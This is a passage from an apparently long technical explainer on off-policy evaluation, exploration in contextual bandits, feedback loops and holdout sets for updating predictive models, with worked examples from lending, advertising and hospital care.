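|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Approve | 1 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 0.74 | Refuse | 0.98 | 0 | No | 0 |
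| 0.72 | Approve | 0.02 | 0.2 | Yes | 10 |
| 0.60 | Approve | 0.02 | −0.8 | No | 0 |

The average contribution over the whole log is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's profit per applicant. The bank can use the same log to test a threshold of 0.75 or a rule based on income. Dudík and colleagues point out that overlap is necessary only for the actions the new policy might take.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, compare off-policy evaluation with A/B testing, in which each policy needs its own share of live cases. Off-policy evaluation can test each policy on every case where it would have chosen the action actually taken, so the number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. In their example, testing a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests.

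The Bing study tested such an estimate. The researchers randomly varied the minimum score that an advertisement needed for a prominent place on the results page. They multiplied it by a factor that was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases, and collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used these pages to estimate the effect of lowering the minimum by 18%, and the estimates closely matched the results from a separate set of pages on which the minimum actually was about 18% lower. Estimates for changes outside the tested range were much less certain.

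With the same data, the researchers also made the estimates reliable over a wider range by basing the weights on the probability of each set of advertisements instead of each minimum score. This works because different minimum scores often lead to the same advertisements, and users react only to what they see.

*A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024), another advertising study, recommends using randomised data to choose a new policy and check it with an off-policy estimate, then testing it live.

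Learning from randomised decisions depends on a log that records the features, action and propensity as they were at the moment of decision, with the outcome added later. Agarwal and colleagues describe several ways logging can go wrong. A system may store a link to a customer's record instead of a copy, so that the training data contain values from after the decision. An editor may replace the story the algorithm chose, so that the log pairs the editor's story with the probability of the algorithm's choice. A bank would make the same mistake if it logged an officer's final decision with the propensity from the random draw.

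### What each design can show

Organisations can randomise different parts of a decision, and the choice determines what they can learn.

| Design | What it shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a random share of all would-be refusals | How every kind of refused applicant would do | How staff respond to the scores |
| Randomise only just below the threshold | Whether to move the threshold a little | How applicants far below it would do, unless further assumptions hold |
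| Randomise whole sites | The overall effect of using the model at a site | Small effects, unless there are many sites |
| Withhold the score in random cases | What happens when staff decide without the model | How people would do if staff refuse them with or without a score |

A bank does not need to randomly refuse people its model considers creditworthy. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore tested a policy that approves everyone who scores above the threshold and gives the others a chance of approval that shrinks as their scores fall. Because that chance never reaches zero, the bank can still correct any mistaken refusal.

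*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes a method that limits the risk further by rejecting everyone below a second, lower cut-off. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score above 650 and estimates that those who would default have a median score of 600. If the would-be defaulters' scores form a symmetric bell curve, the method sets the lower cut-off at 550, so that half of the would-be defaulters between the cut-offs should score below 600. The bank then approves a random share of applicants between 550 and 650. If more than half of those who default scored above 600, the bank raises its estimate of the median, recalculates both cut-offs and repeats the process.

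Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth even though the bank never lends to anyone below the lower cut-off. The proof assumes that the distribution of scores has a single peak and that the bank is wrong about only one number, such as the median. If people with very low scores differ in some other way, the bank won't find out. They also suggest offering a small loan first, which costs less if the borrower defaults but provides weaker evidence, because someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one.

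Hiding the sepsis warning for a random share of patients would solve the hospital's problem with naive retraining. Staff treat these patients, who form a holdout set, without the model's help. A new model trained on their data then estimates patients' risk when staff get no warning. The drawback is that some patients in the holdout set go into shock that the hospital could have prevented.

Several such trials have involved officials who use algorithmic advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses an experiment in which judges received a risk assessment of the defendant in randomly chosen cases. The analysis assumes that the assessment can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) defends this assumption on the grounds that arrested people may not know whether the judge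 has seen an assessment.

The unit of randomisation has to match the decision. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child-protection trial in which social workers saw risk scores for some households and not for others. The researchers randomised households instead of children because a decision to investigate covers every child in the home.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) hid the source of the advice from placement officers, who received a recommended canton (region) for each refugee case. A random half of the recommendations came from an algorithm that aimed to maximise employment, and the rest imitated the usual procedure. Both kinds looked the same, so officers could not favour or distrust the algorithm's recommendations. A computer randomly assigned each case to a group only after an officer had declared it eligible, which stopped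 officers from choosing cases to suit one group.

Randomising case by case can fail when staff learn from the scores they see and apply what they learn to every case. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore distinguishes trials that randomise single decisions, decision-makers or whole groups of decision-makers, and examines whether each trial measured how the effect changed with repeated use. Randomising whole sites separates staff who see the scores from those who don't, but it reduces precision because people at the same site tend to have similar outcomes. For example, if 20 hospitals each treat 500 patients and the correlation between outcomes in the same hospital is 0.02, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 900 randomised individually.

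### Detecting a loop with a little noise

Randomisation can also reveal whether a feedback loop exists. The CheckerBoard method does this by replacing predictions with a fixed pattern. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) describes a gentler method for systems that predict repeatedly for the same items, such as search results. Engineers add a small random number to each prediction before releasing it and check whether the next prediction changes with it. The noise is independent of everything else, so it can affect the next prediction only through a loop. Engineers don't need to know how the loop works, which is useful when many models feed into one another.

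In the simplest case, adding 1 to today's published prediction changes the next one by γ. If ν is the noise, the estimate is the slope from a regression of the next prediction on it:

estimate of γ = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν).

With n independent cases, its variance is approximately

Var(next prediction) / (n × Var(ν)),

where the numerator is the variance the next predictions would have without the noise. Halving the size of the noise therefore quadruples the number of cases required.

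Much of the variation in the next prediction can be predicted from today's. Wager and colleagues subtract this part first, so only the remaining variation adds to the standard error. Suppose there are 50,000 cases, the next predictions have a standard deviation of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the subtraction, the standard error is 0.09, so a loop with γ = 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from no loop. If the subtraction leaves a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the loop would be easy to detect.

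A second version of the method fits a curve instead of a straight line. It also allows for a jump in the curve, because a system may act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. If the noise is small, the jump can be detected only from cases whose predictions are close enough to the threshold for the noise to push them across.

Wager and colleagues tried this version on data from a search engine classifier that engineers were about to connect to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 cases from old logs, used half to fit the model, and added artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. The feedback followed about six rules that raised some features after a high prediction. These rules did not fit the method's assumptions, but the estimated curve still had roughly the right shape. Because the feedback was artificial, the pilot is not evidence of a loop in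 the live system.

### What randomisation does not repair

Randomised comparisons usually assume that the treatment of one case does not affect another. Feedback loops can directly break this assumption, a problem called interference. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video platform that tests a new ranking formula on half of its users. The new formula recommends more long videos. If the platform trains one model on data from both halves, the additional long videos also change what the other half sees. Both formulas then influence both groups, so the test result can differ from what would happen if everyone got the new formula.

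Si proposes training a separate model for each group on the pooled data, with different weights. Suppose long videos make up 60% of recommendations under the new formula and 20% under the old one, so they are 40% of the pooled data. For the new formula's model, each long video gets a weight of 1.5 and each short one a weight of 2/3, which restores the 60% share. Si tested this in simulations. The method doesn't help with other kinds of interference, such as two groups of users competing for the same goods.

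A decision-maker's earlier cases can also affect how they decide later ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) modelled judges whose response to a risk score depends on how often they see one. The researchers kept the same defendants in each group but changed which judges handled them. This changed the measured effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but made little difference for white men.

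Long delays are another problem. A news site can tell within minutes whether a reader clicked, but a bank may wait two years to learn whether a loan it made at random will be repaid. Defaults also tend to show up before full repayments. If the bank trained a model after six months using only finished loans, defaults would be overrepresented in the data, even if it had chosen the borrowers at random. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this bias by waiting the same length of time for every outcome, but this doesn't shorten the delay.

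Agarwal and colleagues note that an off-policy estimate predicts future performance only if the environment stays the same. The Bing estimates also left out any later reaction by users or advertisers, who might adapt if the company changed its policy permanently. If the bank returns to a strict threshold when its experiment ends, it won't notice if the people it refuses become more likely to repay.

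## Why must a continually updated model also explore?

A bank that refits its lending model once a year can repeat a mistake for months after the first defaults reveal it. Online updating shortens this delay by revising the model as outcomes arrive. But a refused applicant produces no outcome, so faster updating doesn't correct a mistaken refusal. Unless the bank also explores by lending to some applicants its model would refuse, it may never discover these mistakes.

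### What faster updating corrects

In the earlier example, a bank overestimated a group whose true repayment rate was 75%, below the break-even rate of 80%. Because it updated its model as results arrived, it corrected the mistake within about 100 loans and lost about 5 units. If it had refitted the model only once a year and 1,000 people from the group had applied in the meantime, it would have lost about 50 units.

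Updating also tracks outside changes in repayment among the people the bank still approves. If a recession makes them less likely to repay, the new records will include more defaults. But if a recovery makes a refused group more likely to repay, the updated model won't reflect this, because the bank gets no new repayment records from that group.

Exploration is unnecessary when the decision has no effect on what the decision-maker can learn. A weather service, for example, finds out whether it rained regardless of its forecast. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) proves a similar result for a seller who already knows how strongly sales respond to price and only has to learn how demand varies with other features. Because this seller learns equally well from every price, it can always charge the price that currently looks best, and its total losses grow only about as fast as the square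 of the logarithm of the number of sales. Always charging that price becomes a problem when the seller must also learn how price affects sales.

### Sales figures that confirm the wrong price

A policy is greedy if it always takes the action that looks best on current estimates. For decades, economists and engineers hoped that greedy decisions would produce enough data to correct the estimates. In a standard test problem, an operator tries to bring an output to a target by choosing an input x. The output is a + bx plus noise, where a and b are unknown. After each observation, the operator fits a line to all the data by least squares and chooses the input that would hit the target if the line were right. Simulations by Anderson and Taylor in 1976 suggested that the input would settle at the correct value. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved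 this by showing that, for some values of a and b, the input has a positive chance of settling at a wrong value.

The same failure occurs in pricing. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) proves this for a seller whose average sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose that true average sales are 10 − p at price p. Average revenue is then p(10 − p), which peaks at 25 when the price is 5. But the seller believes that average sales are 12 − 1.5p, which makes 4 look like the best price. At that price the seller expects 6 sales and gets 6 on average, so the belief appears correct and average revenue stays at 24. A price of 6 would reveal the error, because the seller would expect 3 sales and get about 4, but a greedy seller has no reason to try it.

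There are infinitely many false beliefs of this kind. Den Boer and Zwart's proof covers only the case in which the price gets stuck at the highest value the seller allows, and they admit that a manager who saw this would raise the limit. Their simulations suggest that prices also settle at wrong values within the allowed range, which would be much harder to notice.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, measured how often this happens in a simple simulation. The output is θx plus noise, the true θ is 2.5, and the decision-maker always sets x to 1 less than the current estimate of θ. If the estimate comes close to 1, x comes close to 0, and the output contains almost no information about θ. The estimate got stuck at 1 in 20% of 2,000 runs, each 10,000 periods long. It stayed stuck even when the runs were three times as long.

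A continually updated model that doesn't explore can get stuck even when the world changes. Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fall back repeatedly, and 20% of runs still got stuck.

Den Boer and Zwart's remedy, controlled variance pricing, forces the seller to keep prices varied. The seller charges the price that looks best unless this would leave the prices charged so far too similar, in which case it must choose a price outside a "taboo interval" around their average. The interval shrinks over time. With one choice of settings, its edges are about 0.22 from the average price after 100 periods and 0.07 after 10,000. A wider interval lets the seller learn more but keeps the price further from the best one.

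Some greedy systems vary their decisions without deliberately exploring. In *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a simulated online shop bids for advertisements over repeated selling seasons. Its bids switch on and off as stock and time run down, so a greedy bidder keeps learning how customers click. This bidder outperformed the alternatives when the shop already sold well without advertising. But once its plan sets the bid to zero, clicks carry no information about the effect of bidding, and the bidder stops learning.

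### Three ways to explore

The bank's problem is an example of a contextual bandit, in which a decision-maker repeatedly sees the features of one case, chooses one action and observes only that action's result. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which a gambler can compare only by playing them. Three families of algorithm use different rules for when to try an action that doesn't look best.

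Suppose a bank lends to two groups. In group A, 180 of 200 borrowers have repaid, so the estimate is 90%. In group B, 15 of 20 have repaid, so the estimate is 75%, although the true rate is 85%. A greedy bank approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B forever.

The simplest alternative is ε-greedy. The bank follows the greedy rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. If ε is 0.04 and the random choice is a coin toss, the bank lends to 2% of applicants from B and refuses 2% of applicants from A, and it keeps doing so however much it learns.

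An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm acts on the best repayment rate that is still plausible. One version adds two standard errors to the estimate:

upper bound = p̂ + 2 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n),

where p̂ is the observed repayment rate and n is the number of loans. For group B this gives 0.75 + 0.19 = 0.94. That is above the break-even rate, so the bank approves every applicant from B until the evidence improves. If the true rate were 75%, the bound would fall below 80% after about 300 loans in all, and lending would stop. In the standard theory, the number of standard errors also grows slowly with the total number of decisions, so even a refused group eventually gets another chance.

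Thompson sampling makes the amount of exploration depend on the bank's uncertainty. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the version for outcomes that are either a success or a failure. The bank starts by treating every repayment rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s repayments and f defaults, its belief about the rate is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, a curve that narrows as evidence accumulates. For each applicant, the bank draws one rate at random from the curve for the applicant's group and approves the loan if the draw is at least 80%. Group B's curve is Beta(16, 6), with 23% of its area above 80%, so 23% of applicants from B get loans. Almost all of group A's curve lies above 80%, so almost all applicants from A get loans.

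The chance that the next applicant from group B gets a loan then depends on the algorithm and on the group's record.

| Group B's record | Greedy | ε-greedy (ε = 0.04) | UCB (two standard errors) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 repaid | 0% | 2% | 100% | 23% |
| 100 of 120 repaid | 100% | 98% | 100% | 80% |
| 90 of 120 repaid | 0% | 2% | 100% | 8% |
| 300 of 400 repaid | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.7% |

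The ε-greedy bank explores a group with 20 loans at the same rate as a group with 400, whereas Thompson sampling and UCB explore most where there is little data. Thompson sampling gives each applicant a known chance of approval strictly between 0 and 1, so the bank can reuse its log to test other policies by propensity weighting. UCB's log lacks the overlap this method needs, because UCB approves or refuses each applicant with certainty.

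*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares Thompson sampling with a greedy algorithm on three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. In runs of 1,000 periods, the greedy algorithm sometimes kept choosing one of the worse actions, while Thompson sampling was choosing the best one by the end of the vast majority of runs.

*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2024) compares greedy lending with strategies that explore. Ordinary underwriting, in which a lender approves applicants with the best scores and refits the model to the results, is the greedy strategy. The simulated lender faces four groups of borrowers, and what it learns about one group does not apply to the others. Thompson sampling and a related method outperformed the greedy lender when borrowers behaved as the lender's model assumed, though the greedy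 lender was hard to beat when there was only one group. When borrowers behaved in more complicated ways, the results were limited by the model, a problem that exploration can't fix.

### What the regret rates mean

Researchers compare these algorithms by their regret, the total extra loss compared with always using the best policy. In a bandit problem, the best policy's loss depends on the outcomes its own decisions would have produced, whereas regret in the theory of stable mixtures compares models on the same records.

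The greedy bank forgoes 0.05 units on every applicant from group B, so its regret grows linearly, reaching 500 units after 10,000 such applicants and 50,000 after a million. *Online Learning* (2018) explains that a constant ε also gives linear regret, because the bank never stops making random choices. If ε shrinks at a suitable rate, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

That logarithmic rate depends on a clear gap between the best action and the rest. Without one, the best possible guarantee on regret for A actions and T cases grows in proportion to √(AT), as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows. For two actions, √(AT) is about 141 after 10,000 cases and 1,414 after a million. A hundred times as many cases bring ten times the regret, so the average regret per case falls by nine-tenths. The square root appears because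 T cases are too few to detect differences much smaller than 1/√T, and an undetected difference of about that size adds up to a regret of about √T. Controlled variance pricing comes very close to the same rate.

These guarantees describe long-run growth and leave out constants that can matter more in practice. In *Learning to bid and bundle*, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the problem's structure needed thousands of selling seasons to come within 5% of the best possible result. An agent that had to learn only three numbers about demand avoided most of that learning time.

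### When a refusal reveals nothing

Lending is an unusual bandit problem because the bank learns only from the loans it makes. The ε-greedy bank's random refusals in group A are therefore wasted. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this kind of one-sided feedback in 2000 under the name "apple tasting", after an inspector who learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

The best policy for a simple version of the problem is known exactly. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers a lender whose applicants all have the same unknown chance of repaying. The lender gains 1 − c on a repaid loan and loses c on a default, and each applicant's profit counts for γ times as much as the previous applicant's. If V is the expected future profit from the best policy, then

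V = max{ p̂ − c + γ[p̂ × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p̂) × V(after a default)], 0 }.

The term p̂ − c is the expected profit on the next loan. The term in square brackets is the value of being able to decide again after observing one more outcome. The zero is the value of stopping. Stopping is permanent because no new outcomes can arrive afterwards.

With c = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, a lender that has seen 15 of 20 borrowers repay should keep lending, although it expects to lose 0.05 units on the next loan. A crude plan is enough to show this. Suppose the lender makes up to five more loans, stopping if a borrower defaults. It expects to lose about 0.10 units on these loans, but there is a 27% chance that all five borrowers repay. The record would then be 20 of 25, and lending to 20 more people before deciding again would be worth about 1.7 units. Allowing for the odds and the delay, that prospect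 is worth about 0.44 units now, which exceeds the expected loss of 0.10.

Wei proves that the best policy needs no randomness. The lender keeps lending while the estimate is above a cut-off, which starts well below 80% and rises towards it as evidence accumulates. Early applicants can therefore get loans at estimates that would be too low for later applicants, which Wei calls a kind of "sequence unfairness".

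The policy will still sometimes shut out a good group permanently after an unlucky run. This can happen even when the calculation is correct, because a lender that values the present more than the future can reasonably decide that more evidence would cost more than it is worth. Keskin and Zeevi trace this result to work by Rothschild in 1974. Wei shows that a lender that cares equally about all future applicants should never give up on a group completely, whatever the group's record so far.

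Most lenders use many features, and there is no simple formula for a neural network's upper confidence bound. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't need one. When the model would refuse an applicant, the bank adds that person to the training data as if they had repaid and trains a second copy. If the copy predicts repayment, the bank approves the loan. One invented repayment can change the prediction when the bank has few similar cases, but it has little effect against hundreds of real defaults. As mistakenly approved applicants default, the bank therefore learns to refuse similar ones.

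The method is guaranteed at most logarithmic regret if applicants come from a fixed population and every applicant's true chance of repaying differs from the break-even rate by some minimum amount. The second condition is unlikely to hold near that rate, where lending decisions are hardest. The tests used two public datasets (on incomes and bank marketing) and images of handwritten digits, but no loan data. In these tests, the method matched or beat its rivals. Among the cases the current model would have refused, it was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one.

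Exploration does not always help under one-sided feedback. Pacchiano and colleagues report that in D. Sculley's 2007 study of spam filtering, the apple-tasting method did worse than a plain greedy filter.

### When varied cases make exploration unnecessary

A greedy policy can learn everything it needs if the cases are varied enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proved this for two actions whose average results depend linearly on the features. Under the paper's conditions, the greedy policy's regret grows logarithmically, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

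The central condition is covariate diversity. Let X be the list of a case's features and u any direction. There must be a positive number λ₀ such that, for every u,

the smallest eigenvalue of E[X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀.

Here u is the difference between the estimated effects of the two actions, so the first action looks at least as good in cases where Xᵀu ≥ 0. The eigenvalue measures how much these cases vary in the direction in which they vary least. Under this condition, each action therefore keeps getting cases that differ in every feature, however wrong the current estimates are.

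Suppose there are two features, each equally likely to be +1 (above average) or −1 (below average). Every kind of case has a mirror image, with both signs reversed, that is equally common and equally informative. Any line through the origin either separates the two or passes through both, so each action gets at least half the information, and λ₀ is 1/2.

The result is fragile because it relies on the origin. Most lending models include a constant term, which raises or lowers every applicant's score by the same amount. If the bank's estimate of this term is low enough, refusal looks better for every applicant, so the bank approves nobody and the condition fails. Labels for separate groups also break the condition, as the example of groups A and B shows. Kilbertus and colleagues' simulated lenders, which started too cautious and never recovered, also used a model with a constant term.

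A greedy policy succeeds only with some probability when the condition fails or when there are more than two actions. Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First for this situation, an algorithm that starts out greedy and repeatedly tests whether each action is getting cases varied enough for its estimates to converge. If any action is not, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method.

The strongest evidence for greedy choice is a 2018 study by Bietti and colleagues, which Bastani and colleagues cite. On more than 400 of 524 public datasets, the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of algorithms that explore. So exploration is often unnecessary, and a team with rich, varied data may lose little by skipping it.

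### Late outcomes and old data

Most of this theory assumes that each decision's result arrives before the next decision is made. Pacchiano and colleagues also assume this, though they acknowledge that loan results come late. The delay matters most for UCB. Suppose that group B's true rate is 75%, 1,000 of its members apply each year and results take two years. The upper bound stays at 94% for those two years, so the bank makes 2,000 loans before it sees any results and loses about 100 units. With immediate results, it would have stopped after about 280 loans and lost 14 units. Thompson sampling would approve 23% of the 2,000 applicants and lose about 23 units.

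The bank can limit the damage by counting unresolved loans as evidence when it calculates the margin of error. The margin then shrinks with each loan, and the bank waits for results after about 280.

Drift creates the opposite problem, because the bank has to discard evidence it already has. Suppose that 85% of 1,000 borrowers from a group have repaid when the group's true repayment rate drops to 75%. The average over all past loans would fall to 80% only after another 1,000 loans, whereas an average over the latest 200 would reach 80% after about 100.

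However, a short memory makes a greedy policy more dangerous. An average over 200 loans has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so even if a group's true rate stays at 85%, its estimate will eventually fall below 80% by chance. A greedy bank then permanently stops lending to the group.

Giving old data less weight can help a method that explores, because it makes the method try abandoned options again. Suppose that a bank using UCB has stopped lending to a group after 300 of 400 borrowers repaid, which puts the upper bound on the group's repayment rate at 79%. If old loans lose half their weight each year, the 400 loans count as only 100 after two years. The upper bound rises to 84%, and the bank tries the group again. By contrast, shrinking ε towards zero is suitable only if groups don't change, because the bank will eventually explore too rarely to notice a change.

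Some greedy systems can avoid getting stuck just by forgetting old data. Keskin and Zeevi prove that a decision-maker who adjusts how much past data to use can do this without any forced exploration, even when the unknown quantity changes slowly. Their theorem covers actions on a continuous scale, such as doses and prices, where a noisier estimate automatically makes the actions vary more. A bank that refuses everyone in a group does not get this variation.

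### Why the recorded averages come out too low

Data from a policy that learns as it goes need careful handling, even if the policy explores. Suppose a group's true repayment rate is 80%. The bank makes one loan and makes a second only if the borrower repays. There are three possible records.

| Record | Chance | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 20% | 0% |
| Repayment, then default | 16% | 50% |
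| Repayment, then repayment | 64% | 100% |

The expected average is 72%, although every loan had an 80% chance of repayment. The bank stops lending to a group after an early default, so that group's average stays low, but it keeps lending after an early repayment, and the later loans pull the average back towards 80%. Algorithms that explore have a milder form of this bias, because they also make fewer loans after bad results. For example, if the bank made a second loan to a quarter of the groups whose first borrower defaulted, the expected average would be 74%.

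Propensity weighting removes the bias. The bank gives the second loan a weight of 1 if the first was repaid and 4 if it defaulted, counts a missing second loan as zero, and divides the total by two. The expected result is then exactly 80%.

As the algorithm's estimates become more certain, however, its propensities shrink and the weights grow. The usual confidence intervals, which assume a bell curve, then become unreliable. An analyst can reduce the problem by giving less weight to periods when propensities were very small, though this adds a little bias in small samples. Standard regression results also don't carry over automatically, because earlier outcomes influence which cases each action receives. Bastani and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that their estimates converge.

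Another way to limit the weights is to pool the data from successive policies. In their work on long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues base the weight for each kind of applicant on the chance that at least one of the policies used so far would have approved them. If ten policies each gave a 2% chance of approval, that chance is 18%, so the weights are about a ninth as large as under a single policy.

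## How many cases should be randomised, and who bears the cost?

A hospital can train its new models on a holdout set, a group of randomly chosen patients whom staff treat without a score. It must decide how large to make the set, because too small a set produces a poor model, which harms everyone who relies on it, while too large a set denies many patients the benefit of a good model. A bank that makes some loans at random faces the same trade-off.

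### The best size for a holdout set

Suppose a hospital has N patients in all. It holds out n of them, trains a model on their records and uses the model for the other N − n. Compared with a perfect model, going without a score costs each held-out patient k on average. Errors in the trained model cost each of the other patients a/n, so doubling the holdout set halves that cost. The total is

kn + (N − n)a/n = kn + aN/n − a.

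The last term does not depend on n. The slope of the rest is k − aN/n², which is zero when

n = √(aN/k).

At this size, holding out one more patient costs exactly as much as the improvement in the model saves.

For example, suppose N is 100,000, a is 20 and k is 0.02, which means two more bad outcomes for every 100 patients who go without a score. The best holdout set then has 10,000 patients.

| Patients held out | Extra bad outcomes from missing scores | Extra bad outcomes from model errors | Total |
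|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 780 | 830 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 380 | 480 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 80 | 480 |
| 40,000 | 800 | 30 | 830 |

A held-out set half or twice the best size raises the total by only about a quarter, so the hospital doesn't need to find the best size exactly. But a very small set is much worse. With only 1,000 patients held out, the total is 2,000, the same as if nobody had a score.

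The size of the holdout set grows with the square root of the number of patients, so a hospital group with four times as many patients needs a holdout set only twice as large, and the share of patients held out falls from 10% to 5%. With 10 million patients, the share is 1%. For a clinic with 1,000 patients, the formula gives a holdout set of all 1,000, so the clinic is too small to train its own model.

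Liley and colleagues suggested holdout sets in 2021 as one of three remedies for the bias of naive retraining. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2023), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues developed the theory, replacing a/n with any learning curve, which shows how a model's performance depends on the amount of training data. They proved that the holdout set has a single best size if more data always helps, with diminishing returns, and if a model trained on enough data is better than no model. The best size is always larger than the smallest training set that makes the model as good as ordinary care. If the best size is uncertain, they advised erring on the side of too large a set.

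### Four ways to keep a model up to date

A changing population adds a third cost, because each model goes out of date before the next one replaces it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare how the total costs of four strategies grow with N, now the number of patients per year.

| Strategy | What the organisation does | Growth of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Regularly retrains on randomly chosen patients who had no score | At most of order N^(2/3), with suitably frequent updates |
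| No update | Keeps the first model | At least in proportion to N |
| Naive update | Retrains on patients who had a score | At least in proportion to N |
| Any other biased method | Makes predictions that keep some average error, however much data there is | At least in proportion to N |

The proofs assume that patients' risk without a score drifts gradually but not negligibly. They also assume that a model's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that the harm to each patient is proportional to this error.

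Naive updating fails even in a very large hospital. If the current score is inaccurate, it harms patients now. If it is accurate, staff prevent many bad outcomes, so the records understate the risk patients would face without the score, and the next model is wrong. The harm therefore can't be small in two successive periods.

A simplified calculation shows where the power 2/3 comes from. Suppose the hospital updates its model m times a year, with a new holdout set of n patients each time. If drift between updates costs each patient b/m on average, the yearly cost is approximately

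kmn + aN/n + bN/m.

The product of these three terms is always kabN², so their sum is lowest when they are equal. Each is then the cube root of kabN², which grows in proportion to N^(2/3).

With the earlier figures and b = 0.002, the hospital should update once a year and hold out 10,000 patients, or 10% of its total, which results in 600 extra bad outcomes. A system with 1,000 times as many patients should update ten times a year and hold out 100,000 each time, or 1% of its patients overall. It has 100 times as many extra bad outcomes in total, but only a tenth as many per patient.

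This result depends on updating the model more often as the population grows. If the interval between updates stays fixed, the loss from drift grows in proportion to the population size N, even with a holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that, with a short enough interval, the holdout strategy is still nearly as good as an imaginary "oracle" that gives every patient a score but can also observe what their risk would be without one. The other strategies remain worse than the oracle, however large the population.

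Frequent updates also help only if outcomes arrive quickly. A bank that waits two years to learn whether borrowers repay can refit its model every month, but the model will still describe applicants from two years ago. The bound also assumes that harm to patients is proportional to the square of the error. If harm is proportional to the typical size of the error instead, the bound rises to order N^(4/5). If the model is too simple to fit the true risks, some error remains however large the holdout set is, and total harm again grows in proportion to N.

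### When randomisation can stop

If conditions don't change, the outcome of a randomised case stays informative forever. Each new case therefore adds less to what the organisation already knows, and the organisation can gradually randomise fewer cases. Suppose the hospital expects 100,000 patients a year for ten years and their risks stay the same. With N equal to one million, the formula for a single holdout set gives about 31,600 patients. The hospital should hold them out as early as possible and then stop. Bandit algorithms that gradually reduce their exploration use the same principle, but don't need a number fixed in advance.

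Under drift, old randomised cases describe a population that no longer exists. With b = 0.002, the hospital should hold out 10,000 patients every year, or 100,000 over the ten years. If the cost of drift is eight times as high, it should update four times a year with 5,000 patients each time, which doubles the yearly number to 20,000. (Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't consider pooling the latest holdout set with earlier ones, which could reduce these numbers when drift is slow.)

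The hospital can't know in advance whether the risk without a score will change, and it can't detect a change from patients whose treatment was guided by scores. This is a reason to keep a small holdout set even when the model seems settled. With a yearly sample of 400 patients and a risk of about 50%, the hospital could estimate that risk to within about 5 percentage points. The sample would be too small to train a good model, but large enough to show that the hospital needs a new one.

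### Why untreated patients can't serve as the holdout set

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why using the records of the many patients who receive a score but no extra treatment can't replace withholding scores from some patients. The model should predict a patient's risk under ordinary care without a score, and ordinary care includes treating some patients. Patients whom doctors leave untreated also differ from the rest.

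Suppose that 1,000 pregnant women have identical records, but 500 of them have a warning sign that doctors notice and don't record. The doctors give these 500 women aspirin, which lowers their risk of a complication from 10% to 6%. The other 500 get no aspirin and have a risk of 2%. Under ordinary care, 40 of the 1,000 women develop the complication, a rate of 4%. A model trained only on the untreated women's records would predict a risk of 2%, half that rate.

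A more sophisticated method is to estimate the risk with and without aspirin separately, then ask doctors how often they would prescribe it without the score. This fails if the score leads doctors to give aspirin to every woman of a certain kind, because the records then contain no similar women who went untreated. The unrecorded warning sign is still a problem, because the score can change which women with the sign get aspirin.

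Some patients may form a natural holdout set, for example because their doctors choose not to use the score. Their records are suitable only if both the patients and their doctors' decisions are typical of care without a score.

### A holdout set for pre-eclampsia

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to ASPRE, a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. Aspirin reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia but has a slight risk of its own, so doctors don't give it to everyone.

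The example has 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is 400,000. It assumes doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest assessed risk. Without ASPRE, doctors would choose this 10% using existing guidelines, which would identify only about 20% of the women who go on to develop pre-eclampsia.

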